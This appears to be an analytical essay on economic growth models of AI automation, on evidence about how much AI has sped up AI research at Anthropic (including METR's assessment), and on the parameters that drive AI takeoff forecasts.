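The share of work that AI can do also varies by field. In pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking, Jones expects that superhuman AI could multiply progress enormously. In drug development or particle physics, the need for experiments would limit progress. AI research has features of both. Much of the work is writing code and interpreting results, but testing an idea still takes chips and time.

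## How much of the acceleration would reach the wider economy?

A laboratory that did ten times as much research would still sell its models to an economy that includes hospitals, farms and building sites. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor the internet changed that rate for long.

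### Why abundant goods lose weight

When inputs are complements, people spend a smaller share of their money on whatever becomes plentiful. In the CES function, an input's share of spending is proportional to

(quantity of the input / total output)^((σ−1)/σ).

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1. If an input then becomes ten times as plentiful relative to total output, its relative price falls a hundredfold, so its share falls to a tenth of what it was.

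Computers have followed this pattern since about 2000. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of US business income paid to owners of computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 per cent. The share rose while firms were finding new uses for computers faster than prices fell. AI may be in a similar phase now, so growing spending on AI is weak evidence about its later weight.

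They also calculate what the economy would gain if some of its tasks became free and unlimited. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software is about 2 per cent of US GDP, and the tasks of all cognitive workers are an estimated third or so. The formula assumes that people who used to do the free tasks don't take up other work. The last column of the table shows what happens if these people and the equipment they used move to the remaining tasks and are just as productive there.

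| σ | Gain from free software | Gain from free cognitive work | The same, if people and equipment move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 66% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 406% |

Acemoglu's estimate was small because he assumed modest savings on a few tasks. Here the savings are unlimited, yet free software still adds very little. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) reports a later calculation by Jones in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs and GDP rises by only 19 per cent. The formula gives the same result when σ is 0.2. But the table shows that, at low values of σ, whether displaced workers find other useful work matters more than the exact value of σ.

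### Where past growth came from

Jones and Tonetti use a task model to explain how automation contributed to past growth. Each sector has a fixed set of complementary tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. Firms choose whichever is cheaper. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, but they first did it by hand, then with an ox and plough, and later with a GPS-guided tractor.

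No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches and summarises published sources. For each sector, it listed at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do and estimated how far firms had automated each one in different decades. Jones and Tonetti averaged these estimates. For American private business, the automated share rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with about 4 per cent in computer manufacturing.

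Switching a task to a machine adds nothing to productivity at first, because firms switch when the two options cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving much faster than a person would have. Jones and Tonetti express this as

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead,

where the baseline covers improvements in people's work and all other sources, and the lead is how much faster machines improve than people. For private business since 1950, they estimate a baseline of at most −0.1 per cent a year and a lead of at least 3.6 percentage points. With capital earning 35 per cent of income, this accounts for the actual productivity growth of 1.2 per cent a year.

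If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did, but their share of income would have fallen to almost nothing.

These numbers depend heavily on Deep Research's estimates. When Jones and Tonetti halved the automation rate, the lower bound on machines' lead in private business dropped from 3.6 points to 0.1. They call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times. They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks where labour is most expensive, which seems reasonable but needs testing.

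### An explosion that starts slowly

Jones and Tonetti simulate a future in which new ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks in both production and research. One scenario continues past trends in private business. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Continuing the past | Everything improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
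| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060 if machines can eventually do every task |

In the slower scenario, the results look the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or people keep 3 per cent of tasks forever. The faster scenario became faster still in Jones's (2026) slides for a May 2026 talk, also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, which show its growth rate reaching 13 per cent. The blogger Bayesian Investor dates that rate to 2040 in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026).

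Jones and Tonetti attribute the slow start to weak links, that is, to a σ well below one. Bayesian Investor also traces their slow growth almost entirely to σ, though he expects automation to go much faster than they assume. Jones and Tonetti's own equations show how much each of the two matters. If capital's share of income is stable, income per person grows each year by about

0.5% + x/(1−σ),

where x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year and 0.5 per cent is the assumed improvement in people's own work.

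| Remaining tasks automated each year | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business) | 2.6% | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| 4% (computers) | 5.5% | 6.2% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 13% | 15% | 21% |
| 20% | 26% | 29% | 41% |

(The simulations also include a small drag on productivity that fades over time, which is why growth starts nearer 2 per cent in the slower scenario.)

Growth depends so much on the remaining human tasks because σ is low. But the slow start comes mainly from assuming that automation begins at its historical pace. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 adds one percentage point to growth in the top row, while automating 20 per cent of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1.7 per cent adds 26 points. An earlier version of the model supports this. In Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 slides, with σ at 0.5, income in 2060 is 19 per cent above its old trend. That is not far from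 the 13 per cent they found in March with σ at 0.3, although they had also changed other parts of the model.

Automation can go much faster than 1.7 per cent a year in some areas, as it did in Anthropic's research during 2026. Jones and Tonetti's examples of hard-to-automate tasks are very different from that work. They include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a confused patient through the night.

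The model uses a single automation process for both goods and ideas, so it can't represent AI research advancing much faster than the rest of the economy. It is therefore better evidence about how automation spreads through an economy than about a software intelligence explosion.

### An economy that builds its own workers

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) asks how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work. He assumes that AI can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost and can also control robots. He rules out new technology, so his result doesn't depend on further discoveries.

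His calculation has four steps:

1. He takes the most detailed US input-output tables, for 2017, and companion tables of the equipment and buildings that each industry holds.
2. He replaces workers with robots and computer chips, which the economy produces like any other goods. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.
3. He has the economy put its output into expansion instead of consumption.
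4. He uses a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together.

Output doubles about once a year. A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change this, because they make up only a small part of what the economy produces. If half of output went to consumption, doubling would take 20 months.

A made-up example shows why such rates are possible. Suppose an economy's factories produce $100 of goods a year, use up $60 of them in materials and repairs, and hold $60 of machines and buildings. The remaining $40 can pay for new machines and buildings, so the factories expand at a continuous rate of 40/60, or 67 per cent a year, and double in about a year. Today's economy couldn't do this because it wouldn't have workers for the extra factories. It also consumes about four-fifths of its output, and most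 of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

The transition from today's economy would take longer. Binder modelled it with 71 sectors and found that total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Prices of physical goods would rise at first because investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers.

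### Building time, materials, energy and land

Construction delays slow this economy without stopping it. Binder finds that it still doubles in well under two years when he includes them. In the invented economy, if every new machine and building takes τ years to come into use, the growth rate g satisfies g = 0.67·e^(−gτ), which gives these doubling times:

| Delay before new capacity works | Time to double |
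|---|---|
| None | 1.0 years |
| 1 year | 1.6 years |
| 2 years | 2.0 years |
| 5 years | 3.1 years |

Even a five-year delay would leave growth far above anything in American history. But this calculation covers only construction, and permits, lawsuits and local opposition could add more time. Binder thinks regulation would slow the expansion but couldn't stop it everywhere, because countries that allowed the robots would become much richer.

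His case on materials is weaker. He argues that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even large cost increases would do little harm. This first-order reasoning ignores how much a material's share of output can rise when it becomes scarce, as oil's did in the 1970s. Suppose mining costs $1 of the invented economy's $60, and factories can't use less ore. If mining becomes ten times as expensive, doubling takes 16 months instead of 12. If it becomes 41 times as expensive, no surplus is left for growth. Binder thinks there are enough minerals for a far larger economy, and factories would probably find substitutes, so his conclusion may still be right, but he can't establish it from mining's present share of output.

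Energy would slow growth sooner. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, and expects climate change to limit how much coal and gas can be burned. At today's costs, an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years to double.

He says little about land, which can't be manufactured. One way to include it is as a fixed factor in a Cobb–Douglas function, as *GATE* does (Epoch AI, 2025). If land had a weight of 5 per cent, growth would be about 30 per cent slower once everything else had grown a thousandfold. With a weight of 10 per cent, growth would be half as fast. Land would matter sooner if it were a strong complement to machines, because its weight would rise as it became scarcer.

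Binder measures physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP, so his figure isn't directly comparable with Jones and Tonetti's. Suppose households spend half their money on manufactured goods and half on services that only people can provide, and σ is 0.5. If goods become a thousand times as plentiful and services stay the same, real consumption only doubles. US data since 1948 show a milder case of this drag. But in Binder's economy, most goods go to factories that are building more factories. These factories don't need more human services with every machine they buy, so investment could keep demand for machines high long after households had enough.

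### Investment and adjustment costs in GATE

GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) combines AI development with the economy's response to it. In the model, more chips and better algorithms let AI do more tasks. This raises output, which pays for more chips. The tasks are complements, but once AI can do a task, that task no longer depends on the number of human workers.

An imaginary planner divides world output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other equipment so as to make people as well off as possible over time. Rapid investment costs extra. If I is the amount of new equipment, K is the existing stock and a is the adjustment parameter, the planner has to pay

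I + a·I²/(2K).

If a is one year, expanding the stock by 10 per cent in a year costs 5 per cent extra, and doubling it in a year costs 50 per cent extra. The model has a similar penalty for chips. Users can also choose whether people move freely to the remaining human tasks or never change tasks.

GATE's default run is very aggressive. According to Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, it has world output growing by 23 per cent in 2027, which is almost certainly too early. *Forecasts of AI Growth Extended* (2025) lists the model's best level of investment for 2025 as about $25 trillion, more than a fifth of world output and far more than investors put into AI that year. The planner in the default run knows how AI will develop and counts every benefit of research, whereas real investors face uncertainty and can't capture all the benefits.

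Potlogea and Ho tested a more cautious version of the model, with investor uncertainty, benefits of research that investors ignore, and workers who can't easily change tasks. Growth still became explosive around the point of full automation. When AI could do 40 per cent of tasks, the simulated world economy was growing by 12 per cent a year, about as fast as East Asian economies at their peak.

GATE reaches these rates without AI doing any research. Investment pays for better algorithms and chips, and the model holds productivity outside AI constant. Epoch AI acknowledges that this makes the model conservative about science. But Epoch AI also leaves out the need for training data and assumes that enough effective computing power will eventually automate every task. The runs are good evidence that complementary tasks and adjustment costs don't by themselves rule out explosive growth, but much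 weaker evidence about when it might happen.

### Elasticities or complete automation?

*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) found that published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 per cent. Most people expect something near the bottom of that range. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, and the median forecast in every group was 2.5 per cent GDP growth a year.

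The gains from partial automation depend on elasticities of substitution (σ). The dispute over free software and free cognitive work is also about these elasticities, and so is the question of how much scarce minerals or land would hold back an automated economy. In all these cases, a higher σ makes the gains larger.

Jones and Tonetti disagree with Binder mainly about how completely, and how soon, machines can replace people. They agree that growth can explode once machines do everything. Binder also argues that a few leftover tasks wouldn't matter for long. If people had to do one task in 20, everyone could move to that task, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short, even if σ is zero. With σ at 0.3, the limit would be 72-fold if everyone could move, but only 3.6-fold if nobody could change jobs. Binder's argument therefore depends on whether truck drivers and accountants whose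 jobs were automated could learn the remaining work.

Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general physical work about as well as people by around 2030, and growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. Once robots can do this work, the elasticity between human and automated tasks would hardly matter, though energy could still be a bottleneck. He estimates that such robots would arrive in the 2040s or later in Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, and thinks this difference in timing explains nearly all of his disagreement with them about growth.

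Even with full automation, growth depends on how much people choose to reinvest. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy holds capital worth 2.5 years of output, loses 5 per cent of that capital to wear each year and invests 20 per cent of output. If machines could do all the work but didn't improve, capital would grow by 0.2/2.5 − 0.05, or only 3 per cent a year. Investing half of output would raise this to 15 per cent, and investing all of it to 35 per cent, enough to double capital in about two years. Binder's economy doubles faster, probably because an economy devoted to expansion needs few houses, shops and offices.

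## How much has AI sped up AI research so far?

Growth models can show what would follow from faster AI research, but they can't measure how much faster it already is. The best evidence of the speedup so far comes from one company, Anthropic. Its typical engineer now produces about eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and some of its staff say AI makes them twelve times as productive. But METR estimated in November 2026, after eleven weeks at the company, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. These figures can all be roughly right, because code output, staff productivity and the pace of model improvement are different things.

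### From 80 per cent of the code to 8 per cent faster progress

People often confuse four quantities:

- the share of code that AI writes
- the gain on one task, such as coding
- uplift, the gain in researchers' total output
- acceleration, the resulting rise in the pace of AI progress

AI can write most of a company's code and still barely speed up progress. Suppose 100 hours of software work used to consist of 50 hours writing code and 50 hours designing and checking it.

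1. AI now writes 80 per cent of the code almost instantly. Engineers write the rest in 10 hours and still spend 50 on design and checking. Coding therefore takes 60 hours instead of 100, a gain of 1.7 times.
2. Coding used to take half of researchers' time. With a weight of 0.5 in a Cobb–Douglas function, their uplift is 1.67^0.5, or about 1.3.
3. Research also needs chips for experiments. If labour has a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, algorithms improve 1.29^0.55, or 1.15, times as fast.
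4. Half of all progress comes from bigger training runs, which grow no faster than before. Overall progress is therefore (1.15 + 1)/2, or 1.08, times as fast.

The same steps work for a larger gain in coding, and they can also run backwards from a doubling of overall progress.

| | AI writes 80% of the code | Coding 8 times as productive | Progress twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in coding | 1.7 | 8 | 54 |
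| Researcher uplift | 1.3 | 2.8 | 7.4 |
| Pace of algorithmic progress | 1.15 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Pace of overall progress | 1.08 | 1.4 | 2 |

If AI sped up only coding, coding would have to become 54 times as productive to double the pace of progress. A company that has really doubled its pace through AI must therefore be using it to speed up much more than coding.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) also works backwards from a doubling. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic. She estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Because she gives labour and compute equal weights, the uplift has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. Easy improvements also run out sooner when progress is faster, so the uplift must keep growing to hold the new pace. She guesses that the uplift today is about ten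 times. By this she means that each researcher gets through ten days' work in a day, which is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers.

### Gains on a single task

The largest speed-ups are on narrow tasks. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. Anthropic says that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But these figures measure how much faster the program ran, not how much sooner researchers finished their work.

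METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This compares a newer model with an older one, so the gain over working without AI could be larger.

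METR had earlier tried to measure that larger gain by comparing software developers' work with and without AI. It found that early-2025 tools slowed experienced developers down, but METR (2026) reported in February that newer tools probably speed them up. By then the method had begun to fail, because developers expected so much from AI that they kept the tasks where they thought it would help most out of the study. METR therefore thinks its measured speed-up was probably too low. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have changed who took part.

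Gains on well-defined tasks don't carry over fully to research, partly because someone has to choose what to do next. Anthropic tested how well Claude makes that choice at 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn. Claude saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step, and another copy of Claude judged whether that step was better than the researcher's. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better about 20 per cent of the time.

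Claude did much better when people had already chosen the problem and how to score it. On one AI safety problem, two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between a weak and a strong result in about a week. Claude agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute, although their solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

### What eight times as much code implies

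In a note published by METR (2026) in July, Thomas Kwa calculates researcher uplift from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. He assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI, that a line of code is worth as much as before, and that AI helps only with coding. A Cobb–Douglas function then gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

Other CES functions give surprisingly similar answers. Let G be the gain in coding productivity, M the rise in the amount of code and U the uplift. If researchers can divide their time between coding and other work as they like,

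U = [0.5·G^(σ−1) + 0.5]^(1/(σ−1)), and M = G^σ · U^(1−σ).

With M at 8, these equations give:

| σ | Implied gain in coding productivity | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | About 1,000 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.9 |

A lower σ makes each gain in coding less useful to the rest of research. But it also gives researchers less use for extra code, so an eightfold increase in code implies that coding has become far more productive. When σ is close to one, the two effects cancel if the amount of code has risen by a factor of e², about 7.4, which is close to eight. Kwa concludes that coding tools alone have more than doubled researchers' output under all these functions.

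The result depends much more on the other assumptions. With coding's weight at 0.3, the Cobb–Douglas uplift falls to 1.9. If the extra code is also worth only half as much as the line count implies, so that M is 4, the uplift falls further to 1.5. Anthropic says that eight almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. It also reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. So an uplift above two from coding alone is plausible, but we can't establish it from Anthropic's line count.

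### Asking the people who use it

In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median reported productivity gain from Mythos Preview was fourfold, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what exactly the question was and how long people spent answering it, and suggests that Anthropic stop publishing such surveys if it doesn't find them very meaningful.

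People may also confuse speed with value. When METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times. An example from Anthropic shows how this gap can arise. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. But nobody had been willing to spend four years on it, so the fixes were presumably worth less than four years of a person's work.

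Developers can also use surveys to argue that AI is doing rather little. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a staff survey as part of its case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the case also relied on internal tests and monitoring that the public couldn't see. In its original review, released in May, METR found the evidence inadequate. The survey had too few respondents and too coarse a choice of answers, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. It still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of its own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated an important field.

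Cotra reports that by the autumn, Anthropic staff were informally claiming an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models. In the earlier chain, an uplift of 4 makes overall progress 1.6 times as fast, and an uplift of 12 makes it 2.5 times as fast. These claims are therefore less extreme than they sound, but they still need checking against how fast the models actually improved.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

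METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt at such a check. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They also saw the company's forecasts for a future model. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that they didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

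METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Taking other evidence into account, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |
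| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when it includes all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate. Or rival companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case 1.4 could be an underestimate.

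Anthropic had reached a similar figure. In a public report in August, it called the speed-up from AI significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, called it more likely too high than too low, and said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

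The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup. According to Cotra, the company crosses it if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. She reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

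Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence was open to more than one interpretation. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

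*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These low expectations make it less likely that METR's finding merely reflects what its team expected to see.

### Was it only one good model?

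Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old AECI trend when Anthropic announced it, which put it about five months ahead of that trend. The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises two doubts about the jump. Anthropic may have used an unusually large amount of training compute, in which case later models would fall back towards the old pace. It may also tune its models more for its internal tests than for public ones, which would inflate its scores. The writer Ramez Naam used Claude Opus to convert Mythos Preview's score to the public index, where such tuning would matter less.

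The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only one point above the old trend, within the usual margin of error. This gave the sceptics some support at first, but Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so its score was weak evidence of how fast the company's best models were improving.

Later measurements are hard to reconcile with a one-time jump. Mowshowitz writes that the released models alone could still fit a single jump with the same pace of progress before and after it, but he thinks Anthropic's recent internal models rule that out. Including them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. Naam's concern about the scale is harder to dismiss, because the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, and some ways of analysing the AECI scores show almost no acceleration.

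Another weakness of benchmarks is that they mostly consist of tasks with clear answers. One alternative is to count discoveries. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for signs of a faster rate in public records of discoveries in cyber security, mathematics and algorithms, according to METR's *Notes*. But discoveries can speed up without AI research speeding up. Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and one finished model can do that even if its successor is slow to arrive. New algorithms are more relevant, but companies keep many of theirs secret.

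Revenue growth is another possible measure. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so combined growth would have sped up as Anthropic's share of the total rose, even if neither company's growth had.

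### AI's share of the credit

METR guesses that about 80 per cent of the present acceleration is due to AI, but calls this substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". That fits Anthropic's catalogue of its research work, most of which still needed closer human supervision in August.

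Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's true share is below 50 per cent. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments need compute too. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has good reason to give them more chips, since otherwise their experiments would have to wait. Tadepalli therefore expects research compute to have grown along with AI's contribution to labour.

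This matters a lot in the chain from the start of this section, where doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. That takes an uplift of 7.4 if research compute stays on its old path, but only three if compute for experiments is also three times what it would otherwise have been. In that second case, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the faster algorithmic progress and compute for 45 per cent. Applying that split to METR's 80 per cent attributes 44 per cent to AI labour.

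Whether to credit AI with the speedup from the chips depends on the question. Anthropic might never have assigned them to research if AI hadn't made its researchers so productive. But a software intelligence explosion would have to happen with a fixed stock of chips, so only the part of the speedup due to labour is relevant to it.

### Is the acceleration feeding itself?

Even if the pace of AI progress has doubled, it may not still be rising. A single large uplift would also make progress faster for a while, and a new training method could do the same, without any feedback from AI.

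Epoch AI tried to tell these possibilities apart by fitting different curves to four measures of AI capability since 2023. Progress had sped up on three of them. A pair of straight lines, the second steeper than the first, best predicted the data left out of the fitting. The change in slope seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A self-sustaining acceleration should eventually look more like a hyperbola, which keeps getting steeper.

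A year is probably too short to distinguish between the two cases of full automation described earlier. A sixfold gain in algorithmic efficiency would make progress 20 per cent faster if returns to research were 1.2, and 16 per cent slower if they were 0.8. METR's interval for AECI, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to show that difference. AI also does only part of the research so far, which would make the difference even smaller.

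In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers what the report shows about each stage of the loop. He now thinks better models add much more to research labour than he previously thought. He is less sure how much that labour can achieve without more chips. He argues that a doubling from labour alone would rule out the most severe compute bottlenecks, but that shortages could still appear later. Progress might also depend on algorithms that only work in ever larger training runs.

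Even the first part of that argument holds only if research compute stayed on its old path. In the chain, if σ between labour and compute were 0.5, unlimited labour could make algorithms improve at most 2.2 times as fast and overall progress at most 1.6 times as fast. If labour alone had doubled the pace of overall progress, that would therefore be strong evidence for a higher σ. But 1.6 is within METR's range, and Tadepalli's extra chips would raise the limit.

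Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis and METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, so outsiders can't use them to calculate whether the feedback loop of AI improving AI research would sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips.

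## Which parameters decide the takeoff forecasts?

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled led several forecasters to revise their dates within two weeks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expect AI to outdo the best human AI researchers sometime in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. Others looked at much the same evidence and expect no sudden change. The models behind these forecasts have a lot in common, but each leaves out something that is decisive in another.

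The forecasts also use different milestones. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) warns that when a milestone seems only a few years away, changing its definition can double or triple a median forecast. Cotra counts AI research as fully automated once the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and slow down by less than 25 per cent. The AI Futures Project asks whether a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. A company could pass the AI Futures Project's test and fail Cotra's if people and AI together achieved much more than AI alone.

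### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson defines takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. He measures the gap between the two in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. His best guess was that the second AI would need 10,000 times as much as the first.

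The model runs in a loop:

1. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in software and hardware research.
2. That share, together with the compute for experiments and for AI workers, determines total research effort.
3. A growth model like Jones's turns the effort into better algorithms and chips.
4. Better algorithms and larger training runs raise effective compute, and the loop starts again.

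*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* forecasts a takeoff of about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* describes the size of the effective-compute gap as the model's most important parameter.

Training compute for the largest models has grown about 4.5-fold a year. If algorithms also improve 2.7-fold a year, effective compute grows about twelvefold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold gap would take 3.7 years to cross without any help from AI. A hundredfold gap would take 1.8 years, and a millionfold gap 5.5 years.

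With Davidson's original settings, his model forecast that AI would be able to do all these tasks in 2040. But compute and algorithms then grew faster than he had expected. With the newer data, the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025). GATE, which takes a similar approach, gives 2034.

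### Fitting ten years of progress into one

Davidson and Houlden start where the 2023 takeoff ends, once AI does all of a company's AI research. They estimate how much progress better software alone could deliver within a year, measured in years of progress at the recent combined pace of software and hardware. They give about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years' worth of progress and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten.

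These two results depend on different parameters. At the growth rates above, three years of combined progress would multiply effective compute by about 1,800. Algorithms alone, improving 2.7-fold a year, would take 7.5 years to do that, so to do it in one year they would have to improve 7.5 times as fast as usual. Davidson and Houlden's median initial speed-up is eight, so one year could bring more than three years of progress without further acceleration, even if the returns to research, r, were only one.

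Ten years of progress would require algorithms to improve 25 times as fast on average. The pace would have to keep rising after the initial jump, so r matters a great deal. The room left for improvement also matters a great deal, because ten years of progress amounts to nearly 11 factors of ten. If the room left is near the bottom of the estimated range of 6 to 16 factors of ten, software would reach its limits before making ten years of progress, whatever the value of r.

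The limit is also the number they know least about. They based it on interviews in which people guessed how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain. A commenter argued for a much wider range, which would make the most dramatic explosions more likely, and Davidson agreed that the criticism was fair.

The practical effect of a given gain is also uncertain. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold gain might provide 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. By that estimate, a company that began with 30,000 AI researchers working at 30 times human speed would have 30 million working at 120 times human speed.

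### Coding first, then judgement

The AI Futures Model covers the years before full automation as well as those after it. It has three stages:

1. AI takes over coding. This stage ends with an Automated Coder, which could replace a company's entire coding staff.
2. AI acquires research judgement, which forecasters call "research taste": skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher.
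3. AI does all the research. Progress may then speed up until it nears the limits of intelligence, or fizzle out until the company gets more chips.

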